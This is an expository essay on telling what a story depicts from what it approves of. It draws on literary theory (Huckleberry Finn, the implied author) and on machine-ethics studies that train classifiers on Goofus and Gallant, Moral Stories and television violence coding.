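# Telling what a story depicts from what it approves of: methods and their errors

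## What a story shows and what it approves of

Stories depict many acts that they do not approve of. Most detective novels open with a murder, tragedies turn on betrayal, and the heroes of trickster tales lie constantly, but hardly anyone thinks a detective novel recommends murder. Anyone who wants to learn a community's values from its stories therefore needs a way to infer which acts the text, or its audience, endorses from the acts it depicts. Literary critics and philosophers of art have long worked on that inference, usually one book at a time, and computing researchers now attempt it over large collections of texts.

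The problem arose in 2016 in machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial systems behave acceptably. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it too difficult for programmers to list every human value, and proposed that machines learn values from stories instead. Their paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, hypothesized that a system able to understand stories could learn the values "tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate". Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement of the work presented their technique, Quixote, as a substitute for the "user manual" that human conduct lacks. An Innovation Toronto article of the same title described how the technique worked. An earlier program, Scheherazade, crowdsourced story plots over the internet and derived from them a normal order of events, which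 the researchers call a plot graph. Quixote converted the graph into a reward signal for an agent learning by trial and error, which earned reward when it acted like the protagonist of a story, but not when it acted at random or like the antagonist.

That design treats the protagonist's conduct as approved. The assumption may do little harm when the plots describe ordinary, orderly behaviour, and it suits stories meant to teach manners, such as the children's comic strip Goofus and Gallant. It fails for much other fiction, such as Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose protagonist and narrator is a paedophile.

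### Huck Finn's decision

A passage in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) shows how far a story's moral language can differ from what the story appears to approve of. Huck, the narrator, is a boy who grew up among slaveholders. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. Two swindlers who call themselves the king and the duke have joined them. In chapter 31 the king gives Jim up for forty dollars, and Jim is held captive on Silas Phelps's farm. Huck finds the raft empty, and sits down and cries.

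Huck then considers writing home to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, thinking at first that if Jim has to be a slave, he would be better off near his family. He drops the idea because Miss Watson might sell Jim down the river out of anger, and because everyone would despise Jim for ingratitude. But then he thinks of people at home finding out that he helped a slave to freedom, and his conscience starts "grinding" him. He decides that Providence has caught him stealing the property of a poor old woman who never did him any harm, and he remembers the Sunday-school teaching that such behaviour leads to everlasting fire. He kneels to pray, but the words will not come, and he knows this is because he is pretending to give up sin while holding on to the biggest one of all.

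Huck writes the letter to Miss Watson and at once feels "all washed clean of sin". Before praying, he thinks about how near he came to hell, and then about the journey. He remembers Jim standing Huck's watch on top of his own so that Huck could sleep, Jim's joy when Huck came back out of the fog, and Jim calling him the best friend he ever had. Then he sees the letter. He picks it up, trembling, says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell", and tears it up. He decides to take up wickedness again, since he was brought up to it, and to start by stealing Jim out of slavery.

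Huck condemns his own act with nearly every explicitly moral word he applies to it. Yet most critics read the scene as the moral climax of the book, and in 1895 Twain described the story as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience in which conscience loses.

### Four questions about one act

Part of the difficulty comes from confusing several separate questions. One is what happens in the story. Huck tears up a letter and decides to free Jim, and that is the depicted act, whatever anyone thinks of it.

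Another question is what the narrator or a character thinks of the act. Huck is both, and he disapproves in both roles. He expects damnation while on the raft, and still calls his words "awful" when he tells the story afterwards. This question is harder than it looks because characters say things they do not believe. When a stranger tells Huck that Jim has been caught, Huck answers that it is a good job, to hide his own part in the escape. Readers can also disagree over whether a sentence expresses the narrator's thoughts or a character's.

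Authorial endorsement is the stance that the text as a whole conveys, separately, about the act. It can be approval, disapproval or no stance. *Moral Judgments and Works of Art* (Devereaux, 2004), a philosophical paper on what people are judging when they call a novel immoral, notes that critics can dispute whether *The Merchant of Venice* criticizes, endorses or merely investigates the idea of payment behind Shylock's pound of flesh. The usual reading of Huck's decision is that the novel approves of it.

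Finally, communal endorsement is approval of the act by readers or by the community that produced the story. Assessing it requires naming the community. The neighbours who would have shamed Huck don't count, because they are characters and their opinion is part of what the novel depicts. Real readers differ. Devereaux quotes a colleague of the critic Wayne Booth who thought the novel "just bad education" because of its assumptions about how freed slaves should behave towards whites. A reader can reject the novel's picture of the world for that reason and still agree completely with the novel that Huck was right to tear up the letter.

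Research on language models uses a partly matching vocabulary. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) sorts this work by narrative level: the events in order of time (fabula), their presentation in the text (discourse), the act of narrating (narration), and the context in which people tell and interpret the story (situation). A program that extracts who did what to whom works on the fabula. A study of whether a narrator is reliable belongs to narration, and one that relates features of a text to readers' empathy belongs to the situation. Authorial endorsement has no level of its own, and a reader has to infer it from the events, the presentation and the narrator together.

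The judge, meaning the person or model that does the labelling, also has a view of the act, and that view is easily mistaken for the text's or the community's. Philosophers who write about Huck usually keep their own view separate from these. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, uses the case to study conflicts between sympathy and bad morality, by which he says he can only mean "a morality whose principles I deeply disapprove of". He is giving his own verdict on slaveholding morality and expects his readers to share it. The dispute that followed was also about verdicts on Huck, and establishing what Twain's novel approves of would not settle it. According to *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012), Bennett holds that Huck's failure to turn Jim in is praiseworthy as well as right, while James Montmarquet replies that it cannot be praiseworthy so long as Huck lacks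 the belief that he ought to help.

An annotator with no training in philosophy will seldom be so explicit, and Huck's case makes the confusion hard to detect. A modern judge who ignored the novel's framing and just condemned slavery would correctly label Huck's decision "approved", but only by coincidence. Testing whether a judge is reading the text at all requires stories that approve of something the judge considers wrong.

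### The implied author

If approval belongs to the text as a whole, we still need to say whose approval it is, because texts have no opinions. The real writer's opinions may be unknown, may have changed, or may differ from those a particular book rests on. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), Booth attributed the approval to the implied author, the version of the writer that a reader reconstructs from the work. On this view, saying that a novel approves of an act is shorthand for saying that its implied author does.

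Schmid's handbook entry *Implied Author* (2013) defines the implied author as an author-image that a work evokes through its stylistic, ideological and aesthetic properties. The evidence for this image includes the invention of the characters and events, the logic by which one action leads to another, the choice of a narrator, and the order and wording of the telling. Because the narrator is one of the implied author's choices, the two can disagree. The concept came out of Booth's work on unreliable narrators, whose values differ from those of the work. Huck is a clear example. In chapter 31, the implied author chose to have a frightened boy call kindness a sin, and to place his memories of Jim between writing the letter and destroying it.

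A real author can be more or less dogmatic than the implied author of a work. According to Schmid, the late Tolstoy was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors of his late works, while Dostoevsky's late novels show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked fiercely as a journalist. Letters and interviews, like Twain's remark of 1895, are therefore useful but inconclusive evidence about a novel's values. A work can also have more than one implied author. Schmid finds two in *The Brothers Karamazov*, one who designs the novel as a defence of God and another who undermines that defence.

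Some critics call the implied author superfluous or hopelessly vague. Mieke Bal objected that the concept let critics condemn a text without condemning its author. Tom Kindt and Hans-Harald Müller raised the problem that matters most for labeling stories, which is that neither Booth nor his followers had shown how to identify the implied author of a given text. Schmid grants that such criticisms are legitimate but keeps the concept because, without it, a text's norms are hard to describe when they differ from the narrator's. He also accepts that each reading produces its own implied author, within limits that the text sets, which makes measurement harder. On this view, a label for authorial endorsement records a well-supported interpretation, and careful readers will still disagree on some labels however good the instructions are.

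Devereaux prefers the term "posited author" for a more abstract figure, one that readers presuppose when they read a narrative as something designed. In practice the two ideas serve much the same purpose, but her account of the evidence is stricter than most. She holds that a critic has to interpret the whole text to find its values. She rules out counting offensive words, looking only at what the characters say and do, or looking only at how competent readers are likely to respond. Her own example is Bernhard Schlink's *The Reader*, in which a former concentration camp guard turns out to be illiterate and ashamed of it. Devereaux argues that the novel uses the illiteracy partly to excuse the guard's crimes, not that it approves of them, a distinction that would be lost if the only labels were "approved" and "disapproved".

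If she is right, no single observable feature can stand in for authorial endorsement, though features can still be evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A cue is any such feature of a text or its reception, such as what happens to the person who did the act, the narrator's wording, or readers' reactions.

### The responses a work asks for

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that a work shows an attitude chiefly by prescribing responses to the events it describes. A comedy, for example, presents its events as funny and so prescribes amusement. This is the first step of his "merited response argument", which Stear's *Fatal Prescription* quotes in full to criticize. Audiences may have good reason to withhold a prescribed response, for instance because it would be unethical, like amusement at heartless cruelty. A work that prescribes an unmerited response has to that extent failed,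 so Gaut concludes that a bad attitude shown in this way is an aesthetic flaw. Someone inferring what a story approves of doesn't need that conclusion, but the first step is useful because it replaces a vague question about the text's values with an easier one about what the reader is meant to feel.

*Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art*, a set of teaching notes on Gaut's earlier essay, illustrates this step with two novels. *Jane Eyre* invites readers to want things to go well for Jane. Sade's *Juliette* depicts sexual torture and invites readers to find it attractive, admirable and funny. Because of that invitation, the novel endorses the torture as well as describing it. The notes also distinguish the attitude stated in a work from the one it really expresses. A novel may explicitly condemn the sexual conduct it describes, yet dwell on it in such prying detail that it expresses titillation.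 A program that collected only explicit statements of disapproval would misclassify such a novel as disapproving of the conduct.

The account gives a clear result for chapter 31. Huck recalls Jim's many kindnesses, which builds sympathy for Jim just as the letter threatens him. The reader can then admire Huck even though he thinks he is damning himself.

Stear argues, however, that "prescribe" covers two different things. A work can attempt to elicit a response, presenting it as appropriate while one is appreciating the work, or it can endorse the response, presenting it as appropriate to real things like those depicted. A horror comedy attempts to elicit laughter at a decapitation without endorsing laughter at real ones. Käthe Kollwitz's lithograph of a dying child and a helpless family evokes sympathy for the figures and also endorses the same sympathy for real people in such need. Stear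 also describes "seductive" works, which lead the audience into a bad response, such as amusement at suffering, so that the audience will be ashamed of it afterwards.

Stear's target is Gaut's claim about aesthetic value, but the distinction matters just as much for judging what a story approves of. Laughter, excitement or sympathy shows that a text has produced a response, but not that it recommends that response for life outside the book. Evidence of a recommendation may come pages later, depend on genre, or lie outside the text. Stear thinks that one of two indiscernible works could subtly satirize an attitude while the other endorses it, because their authors had different intentions. Someone who takes the implied author strictly, as a reconstruction from the text, would have to say that the two works support the same readings. The two views give the same answer for most stories but differ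 over deadpan satire, where cues from the text are least dependable.

A label of approval is unclear unless it specifies what the story approves of. *Huckleberry Finn* could be read as endorsing help for fugitive slaves, or as endorsing a broader lesson, such as trusting sympathy over a conscience that society has trained badly. Few of its first readers could have acted on the narrower endorsement, because American slavery had been illegal for almost twenty years when the novel appeared. The broader lesson could apply to them directly, but a reader who admires Huck might still reject it.

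### Measuring how much a cue is worth

Cues point towards approval with different strengths, and the natural measure of strength is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the cue appears with approved acts and how often it appears with disapproved ones:

likelihood ratio = P(cue, given approval) ÷ P(cue, given disapproval)

A ratio of 1 means that the cue carries no information. A ratio above 1 favours approval, and one below 1 favours disapproval. Multiplying the odds of approval before seeing the cue by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

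Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection of stories contains 200 lies, and careful readers have established that the texts approve of 40 and disapprove of the other 160. Things turn out well for the liar after 24 of the approved lies (60 per cent) and 24 of the disapproved ones (15 per cent). A good outcome is a fairly strong cue, since it is four times as likely after an approved lie. But the texts approve of only half of the 48 lies that end well, because they approve of just 20 per cent of lies overall. People who study wrongdoing in fiction ordinarily face this problem.

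Now add another cue, warm words from the narrator about the liar, and suppose that it is just as strong: it accompanies 24 of the approved lies and 24 of the disapproved ones. It is tempting to multiply by four again, which would give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. That would be correct only if, among approved lies and again among disapproved ones, the narrator's warmth had nothing to do with the outcome. Storytellers do not work that way. One who gives a rogue a happy ending will often speak fondly of him too, even while disapproving of what he did. The collection might really look like this:

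| Invented collection of 200 lies | Approved (40) | Disapproved (160) | Odds of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 24 | 24 | 1 to 1 |
| Warm words from the narrator | 24 | 24 | 1 to 1 |
| Both cues, if they were independent | 14.4 | 3.6 | 4 to 1 |
| Both cues, as actually counted | 18 | 9 | 2 to 1 |

The true probability of approval when both cues are present is 67 per cent. Among lies that end well, warm words accompany 18 of 24 approved lies and 9 of 24 disapproved ones, so they double the odds of approval rather than quadrupling them. If the two cues always occurred together, the second would add nothing. Each further cue has to be judged by what it adds to the ones already counted, because a long list of overlapping cues can produce great confidence from very little evidence.

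A likelihood ratio estimated from one collection of stories also may not hold for another. Good outcomes might distinguish approved acts from disapproved ones well in fairy tales but hardly at all in tragedies. Even a ratio that works well on average can mislead about a particular passage. In most fiction, a character calling his own act a sin is probably a good sign that the text disapproves of it, but Huck's chapter approves of the act he calls a sin.

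Studies of cues also report a few other statistics. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a method's label matches the reference label; in the invented collection, a program that always answered "disapproved" would reach 80 per cent. Rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how similarly two lists order the same items, such as characters ranked from most to least admirable. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If two raters each call 80 per cent of the lies disapproved, they would be expected to agree on 68 per cent by chance, so actual agreement on 84 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a small difference on a scale as less disagreement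 than a large one.

Kappa and alpha measure how much raters agree, but not which question they were answering. Annotators could agree perfectly about chapter 31 by giving their own judgment of slavery, without ever considering the novel's framing.

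## Stories written to show right and wrong conduct

In some stories, the author has decided in advance which acts are right and makes that judgment clear. *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip published in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, shows two boys in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always does something he shouldn't, and readers are meant to be like Gallant. Fables that end with a moral are just as open about their purpose, but the moral sums up the whole tale rather than judging each act as the strip does.

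In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic strip *Goofus and Gallant* to train programs to recognise normative behaviour, meaning behaviour that conforms to a society's expected norms. They took the text of the panels published from 1995 to 2017 and labelled all of Gallant's acts normative and all of Goofus's non-normative. Then they replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since a program could otherwise get every answer right by looking for the word "Goofus". This gave them 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing.

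The researchers didn't have to infer which conduct the writers approved of, because the writers had already shown it by giving each action to Goofus or Gallant. The labels reflect the standards of a particular magazine and period, so the researchers left out the older strips. Joanne Jacobs quotes examples of how those standards changed from an article by Julie Beck in *The Atlantic*. In an early strip, Goofus "cries like a baby" after a fall, while Gallant gets up smiling with a bleeding knee. In 2021, Goofus tells another child to stop crying, and Gallant says that crying is fine.

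The most accurate program used BERT, a 2018 language model that had learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. The researchers fine-tuned it by training it further on the labelled sentences from the comic. It then correctly labelled 90.8 per cent of the sentences not used in training, against 61.4 per cent without fine-tuning. Much larger models have since replaced BERT, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design of the test still matters.

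Twenty human participants scored 81.8 per cent on sentences from the strip. BERT scored higher, but it had trained on nearly 700 sentences from the same strip and the participants had not, so the result doesn't show that it understood children's manners better than people do. When the participants called an act normative, they were right 92.5 per cent of the time, but they missed almost a quarter of the acts that the strip presents as normative. The question may partly explain the misses, because the researchers asked participants to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, and behaviour as good as Gallant's is surprising in a child.

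Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, repeated the test of BERT with a somewhat larger training set and reached 94.1 per cent. An off-the-shelf program for telling positive from negative sentiment scored only 62.5 per cent on the same sentences, so BERT had learned more than a preference for cheerful wording.

### Trying the classifier on other stories

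Frazier and colleagues also tested whether lessons from the comic would carry over to other fiction, using two collections. The first came from *Plotto*, William Wallace Cook's 1928 catalogue of plot situations for writers. They kept 900 of its 1,462 situations after removing racist and misogynistic ones. For the second, they picked 800 events by hand from fan-written plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Babylon 5*.

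Neither collection came with labels, so five crowd workers voted on each item. For *Plotto*, the researchers discarded the 38 per cent of situations on which the workers split 3–2, which left 555. For science fiction, they discarded the 44 per cent of events on which at least one worker dissented, which left 445.

Dropping those items is defensible if the aim is a dependable answer key. But it removed the hard cases, so the accuracy figures apply only to sentences on which people largely agree.

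The precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about 74 per cent of the *Plotto* items and about 63 per cent of the science-fiction items had the more common label. A program that always gave that label would be right that often without reading the items. The table compares this baseline with BERT and with XLNet, a similar language model, before and after the researchers gave them labelled examples from the new collection.

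| Accuracy (per cent) | Always the commoner label | BERT, comic only | XLNet, comic only | BERT, with new examples | XLNet, with new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74 | 74.1 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Science fiction | 63 | 65.0 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 83.9 |

When trained only on the comic, BERT did no better on *Plotto* than a program that always guesses the more common label. But it had learned something, because it found about half of the items with the rarer label, all of which that program would miss. Its Matthews correlation was 0.34, on a measure where an uninformative classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This is modest evidence of transfer. The scores in the last two columns are much better, but they depend on labels from *Plotto* itself.

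*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) cites accuracies of 83 and 85 per cent for the earlier work on transfer without new examples. The best such results in the 2019 tables are lower, at 74.1 and 73.1 per cent. The higher figures look more like those for models that had received new examples.

The labels may also mix up what is unusual with what is wrong, because the workers, like the participants who judged the comic, had to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, a paper on teaching norms to machines, distinguishes descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they should do. A child who sees her sister share a toy learns something about what people do, and when their mother praises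 the sister, she learns that sharing is approved. Asking whether behaviour is surprising tests only the descriptive norm. One of the *Plotto* items describes a man deep in debt who forges a friend's name on a note. The workers labelled this non-normative, and it is wrong, but it is hardly surprising in a book of plots. An act of great courage can be surprising even though people approve of it.

However the workers understood the question, they gave their own judgments of isolated sentences. For science fiction, they had to judge by the standards of the fictional universe, which is still different from judging what *Star Wars* approves of. The transfer tests therefore compare the comic's standards with the expectations of American crowd workers. They don't measure whether a program can tell what a new story approves of.

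### What the design leaves out

The experiments show that a model can learn which single sentences describe approved conduct, but not that it can work out approval from a plot, because each label depends on who is acting and each input is only one sentence. "He tore up the letter" might describe spite or, in Huck's case, loyalty to a friend. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their models use no context outside the sentence. *Moral Stories*, a later crowd-written collection, adds the situation and the consequences of each act.

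Even a sentence from the comic can contain more than one act. The 2025 paper gives the example of a boy who says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, but the sentence gets a single label, and the classifier performs poorly on such cases. The editor of *Highlights*, whom Jacobs also quotes, says that Goofus is not all bad and Gallant not all good, and describes Goofus as a boy who often makes thoughtless or unsafe choices. Her distinction between a character and his choices hardly affects labels drawn from the strip, because each boy's choices are so consistent, but it matters a great deal in other stories.

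Frazier and colleagues justify looking beyond children's stories by claiming that protagonists often exemplify the virtues a culture idealizes, while antagonists regularly violate its norms. Quixote relied on much the same assumption. In most fiction, labelling acts by character would turn every exception into an error, such as counting a hero's lies as approved or a villain's kindness as disapproved. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), two of whom also worked on the Frazier paper, concede in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* that many stories require protagonists to do things like use violence for a good end.

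Both boys in the strip face the same situation, so the topic of a sentence is little guide to whether the strip approves, and a classifier has to use what the boy does. Novels rarely supply such matched pairs. In a collection of crime fiction labelled by character, a program might learn to predict approval just from whether a sentence is about police work or burglary.

### Naming the principle

The label "normative" also doesn't specify what the strip recommends. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, showed crowd workers the comics without saying which boy was in them, and asked them to write, in their own words, the social principle he was following or breaking. The researchers collected 900 annotations and discarded those that disagreed with the strip about whether the behaviour was acceptable,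 which left 772. They sorted these into 13 principles, such as politeness, caution and cleanliness.

A model working from text picked the right principle 32.3 per cent of the time and had it among its top three choices 52.9 per cent of the time. Human participants scored 13.9 and 36.9 per cent. The comparison favours the model, which had trained on the researchers' categories and was given whether the principle was upheld or violated. The people also saw only 13 scenes, one for each principle, while the model's test used 155. Still, the people did not do much better than the 7.7 per cent expected from choosing at random among 13 principles. Many scenes fit several principles equally well, and readers who agree that Gallant is behaving properly may give quite different reasons.

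The 2025 corpus had the same problem. It pairs 819 of the sentences with their pictures, and a model that used both judged normativity correctly 76.8 per cent of the time, against 72.9 per cent for text alone and 72.3 per cent for pictures alone. (BERT's 94.1 per cent came from the full set of 1,387 sentences.) When crowd workers chose from a list of 27 principles, their chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.54. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, propose two principles for each scene after telling it whether the boy had followed or violated a norm. In a sample of 100 scenes, human reviewers accepted at least one of the two principles in 93 and both in 61. These figures show that the proposals were plausible, but not that people would have come up with the same principles, because accepting a reasonable suggestion is much easier than agreeing on an answer independently.

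### From classifier to prior

Frazier and colleagues intended their classifier to serve as a prior, a starting bias towards acceptable behaviour that a system could bring to tasks for which nobody had labelled good and bad acts. The 2021 paper tested this idea on agents that learn text games by trial and error. In each game an agent earned reward for completing a task, and the classifier scored descriptions of the available actions. Its output consisted of a normative score N and a non-normative score V, which the researchers used in three ways:

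- *GG-pos*: reward = task reward × N
- *GG-mix*: reward = task reward × (N − V)
- *GG-shaped*: the reward stays the same, but the agent's preference for each action is multiplied by (N − V) before it chooses

In one game, the agent played a superhero who had to stop a bank robbery. The quickest solution involved beating an informant and shooting the robber, and an ordinary agent learned to prefer it. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the longer route of doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. GG-shaped took the longer route more than half the time.

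In another game, the agent was a post-office clerk who had to find and stamp forms and lost some reward by stopping to help people. Only GG-shaped helped people much, and it earned about 40 per cent of the highest task score. The other two probably helped less because their formulas multiply the task reward by a score. Helping earns no task reward, so the result is zero even when the score is very favourable.

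The classifier's scores make the results harder to interpret. In a game about a sports team getting ready to play, chosen because it resembles the comic, the classifier favoured avoiding the team meeting (0.359 to 0.211 on average) more than joining it (0.334 to 0.244). It also rated making fun of others as normative, but not walking north. The wording of the action descriptions was part of the problem. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and in the superhero game GG-mix chose a mixture of good and bad acts with one set of descriptions but strongly preferred good acts with the other two.

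The measure of success in the sports game is also doubtful. GG-pos and GG-shaped chose "normative" actions about 40 per cent of the time, but the paper defines these as all available actions outside the shortest solution, except those that make the quest fail. Taken literally, this definition would include annoying one's team-mates. The superhero game gives better evidence because the researchers compared good actions directly with bad ones.

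Peng and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to change what a language model writes. They had a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model released in 2019, continue sentences from a story collection, and the classifier labelled each continuation. GPT-2 normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its prediction errors. They increased this loss in proportion to its usual size when a continuation was non-normative and left it unchanged when the continuation was normative or neutral. Over repeated rounds, GPT-2 produced fewer non-normative sentences.

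Human raters confirmed the change. The share of continuations they judged non-normative fell from 58.5 to 22.6 per cent for ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life, from 72.9 to 53.1 per cent for *Plotto*, and from 26.6 to 18.3 per cent for science fiction. The comic contributed little to the largest drop, because the classifier trained on it worked badly on ROCStories and the researchers replaced it with one trained on new labels. For the other two collections, they kept the comic-trained classifier but trained it further on labels from each collection.

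Peng and colleagues aptly compare their method to teaching a language model to censor itself. The classifier processes one sentence at a time, so the penalty depends on the act a sentence depicts, not on whether the surrounding story approves of it. In a detective novel, the method would penalize the sentence that reports the murder, even though the rest of the book is about catching the murderer.

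## What happens to the character afterwards

A reader learns more about what a detective novel approves of from the arrest in the last chapter than from the sentence that reports the murder. The arrest is a narrative consequence, meaning something that follows from an act within the story, especially a reward or punishment for the person who did it. The idea that stories should reward the good and punish the bad is usually called poetic justice, after the English critic Thomas Rymer's phrase "poetical justice", which he used in 1678.

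Inferring a story's approval or disapproval from what happens to a character takes several steps. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", for example, a reader picks out an act (the boy raises false alarms) and finds what came of it (when a real wolf arrives, nobody believes him, and in some versions it eats him along with the sheep). The reader then decides whom the result is good or bad for; here it is bad for the boy, so it counts as a punishment. Finally, the reader attributes the result to the author. Lying doesn't attract real wolves, but whoever invents a story about a lying boy also chooses how it ends, and this ending looks like a way of disapproving of his lies.

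Each step can go wrong. Several acts may have led to the same result, or the result may come long after the act. The result may be good for one character and terrible for another. Attributing a judgment to the storyteller also assumes that they were free to choose the ending and chose it because of this act, when the reason could equally have been realism, genre conventions or the need for a sequel.

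### Rewards and punishments on television

Researchers at four American universities recorded the consequences of on-screen violence by hand in the National Television Violence Study, which ran from 1994 to 1997 with $3.3 million from the cable industry's trade association. According to Barbara Wilson's encyclopedia entry *National Television Violence Study*, they taped about 2,700 hours of programmes a year from 23 channels. Each year more than fifty undergraduates trained for about sixty hours and then coded the violence individually.

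*Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), a master's thesis that reanalysed the third year of data, sets out the coding rules. Coders described violence in each interaction, each scene and the whole programme, and recorded most rewards and punishments by scene. A reward was any positive reinforcement that a violent character received or took, whether praise from himself or someone else or a material gain such as money. A punishment could be the character's own remorse, criticism from others, a non-violent penalty such as arrest, or violence by a third party to stop him. Coders marked each as present or absent.

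Under these rules, a coder only had to notice whether somebody on screen praised, paid, criticized or arrested the person who had been violent, not judge whether things went well for that character overall. This probably helps explain the high agreement. Hwang gives median reliabilities of 0.92 to 1.0 for the codes covering praise, material reward and condemnation, compared with 0.74 for whether a character was good or bad.

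If these are plain rates of agreement, as the percentages in Wilson's account suggest, they overstate the reliability of codes that coders rarely used. For example, the theme "violence is wrong" had a median of 1.0, but it appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of violent programmes. Two coders who each applied that code at random 5 per cent of the time would agree about 90 per cent of the time.

Over the three years, 71 per cent of violent scenes contained no remorse, criticism or penalty at the time of the violence, and more than a third of violent programmes had bad characters who were never punished. The project's first report, *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (Seawell, 1997), had already found that perpetrators went unpunished in most violent scenes. Wilson concludes that American television typically presents violence as an acceptable and often beneficial way to solve problems.

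That conclusion includes the attribution step, and the 71 per cent figure does not support it very well. A murder in the opening scene of a detective drama goes unpunished in that scene because the rest of the story is about solving it. The researchers had a good reason to count immediate penalties, because they wanted to know what violence might teach viewers, and children under seven pay most attention to what happens straight away. But a scene that might teach a five-year-old to hit people can belong to a programme that disapproves of hitting. The unpunished scenes also include violence by heroes, which a programme may openly defend.

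The coders separately recorded whether each violent interaction was justified, meaning that the plot presented it as morally correct in the circumstances. Hwang compared 4,731 interactions in which the violent character was good with 7,200 in which the character was bad. The violence was justified in 64.1 per cent of the first group and 5.2 per cent of the second, but she found no meaningful difference between the groups in reward and punishment. On its face, this suggests that consequences were almost useless for telling the violence that programmes approved of from the violence they didn't.

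The coding may have hidden a difference, however. Coders recorded rewards and punishments once for a whole scene, and Hwang then assigned that record to every interaction in it. If a police officer and a robber shoot at each other and the robber ends up in handcuffs, both count as having been violent in a scene with punishment, and the data do not show which of them was punished.

An earlier study of prime-time television by Potter and Ware, which Hwang summarizes, found that heroes received rewards for 92 per cent of their violent acts. This figure needs to be compared with the figure for villains, because a reward that everyone gets is no sign of approval. The trade magazine Kidscreen (1996) reported on an analysis of children's television for Children Now, a Californian non-profit organization. Cooperation and helping were the behaviours most often rewarded, but children who behaved antisocially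 often ended up better off too.

### The outcome shortcut in Moral Stories

A few years before chatbots became common, a machine-learning experiment showed how much a program could gain from reading consequences. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, paid crowd workers to write short stories to a fixed plan and kept 12,000 of them. Each story has seven sentences. One of them, about a man called James and his dog, goes roughly like this:

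- *Norm*: people should keep their pets on a leash.
- *Situation*: James takes his energetic border collie on long walks.
- *Intention*: he wants to tire her out.
- *Moral action*: he walks her on the leash for a full hour.
- *Moral consequence*: she flops down exhausted when they get home.
- *Immoral action*: he lets her off the leash to run about.
- *Immoral consequence*: she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

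Writers chose the norm from three offered by the researchers, who had already removed controversial ones. Both actions had to be plausible ways of achieving the intention, and the writers had to describe them without giveaway words such as "steal". As with Goofus and Gallant, the labels were settled before anyone wrote the story, and each story has a matched pair of acts in the same situation, but these stories also include the consequence.

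The researchers trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to decide whether an action was moral or immoral, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. They built three demanding tests: one with norms unlike those in the training stories, one without the words that most often revealed the answer, and one in which the moral and immoral actions had very similar wording.

| Accuracy of RoBERTa, by what it read | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
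|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding the norm helped, which suggests that the classifier could relate an act to a rule. Adding the consequence removed nearly all the remaining errors, and even without the norm, accuracy was still 98 to 99 per cent. Emelin and colleagues' explanation is that the writers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could find the right answer just by working out whether the consequence was pleasant.

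The writers' instructions asked only for direct and plausible reactions to each act. The researchers remark that the pattern arose naturally and is arguably mostly true to life, which seems too generous. Most dogs that run loose for an hour come home tired and happy, and a story in which James's dog did so would have been just as plausible. But a writer who has just written an "immoral action" can easily feel that it ought to have consequences.

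Many of the consequences in these stories are other people's reactions. The pedestrian's threat, for example, is a complaint about what James did. A classifier given such a sentence may therefore detect a character's judgment as well as the outcome for the actor. The two usually agree in *Moral Stories*, but a crowd in a novel can denounce someone the novel presents as admirable.

In a collection where good acts end well, a classifier that relies on the act itself and one that relies only on the happy ending would both score 99 per cent, so the shortcut can't be detected from the score. They would differ only on stories where the wicked prosper or the good suffer.

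### Labelling film synopses

In *CharMoral*, Bae, Cho and colleagues (2025) wanted to track how characters' morality changes over the course of a film. Labelling every action by hand would have been slow and expensive, so they used a version of BERT that they had trained on *Moral Stories*. They first divided 1,337 film synopses into segments and had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract each character's actions. For each action, GPT-4o also wrote down the situation, intention and consequence where it could find them. The BERT classifier then used these sentences to label the action moral or immoral. It labelled 103,836 actions, a little over half of them immoral.

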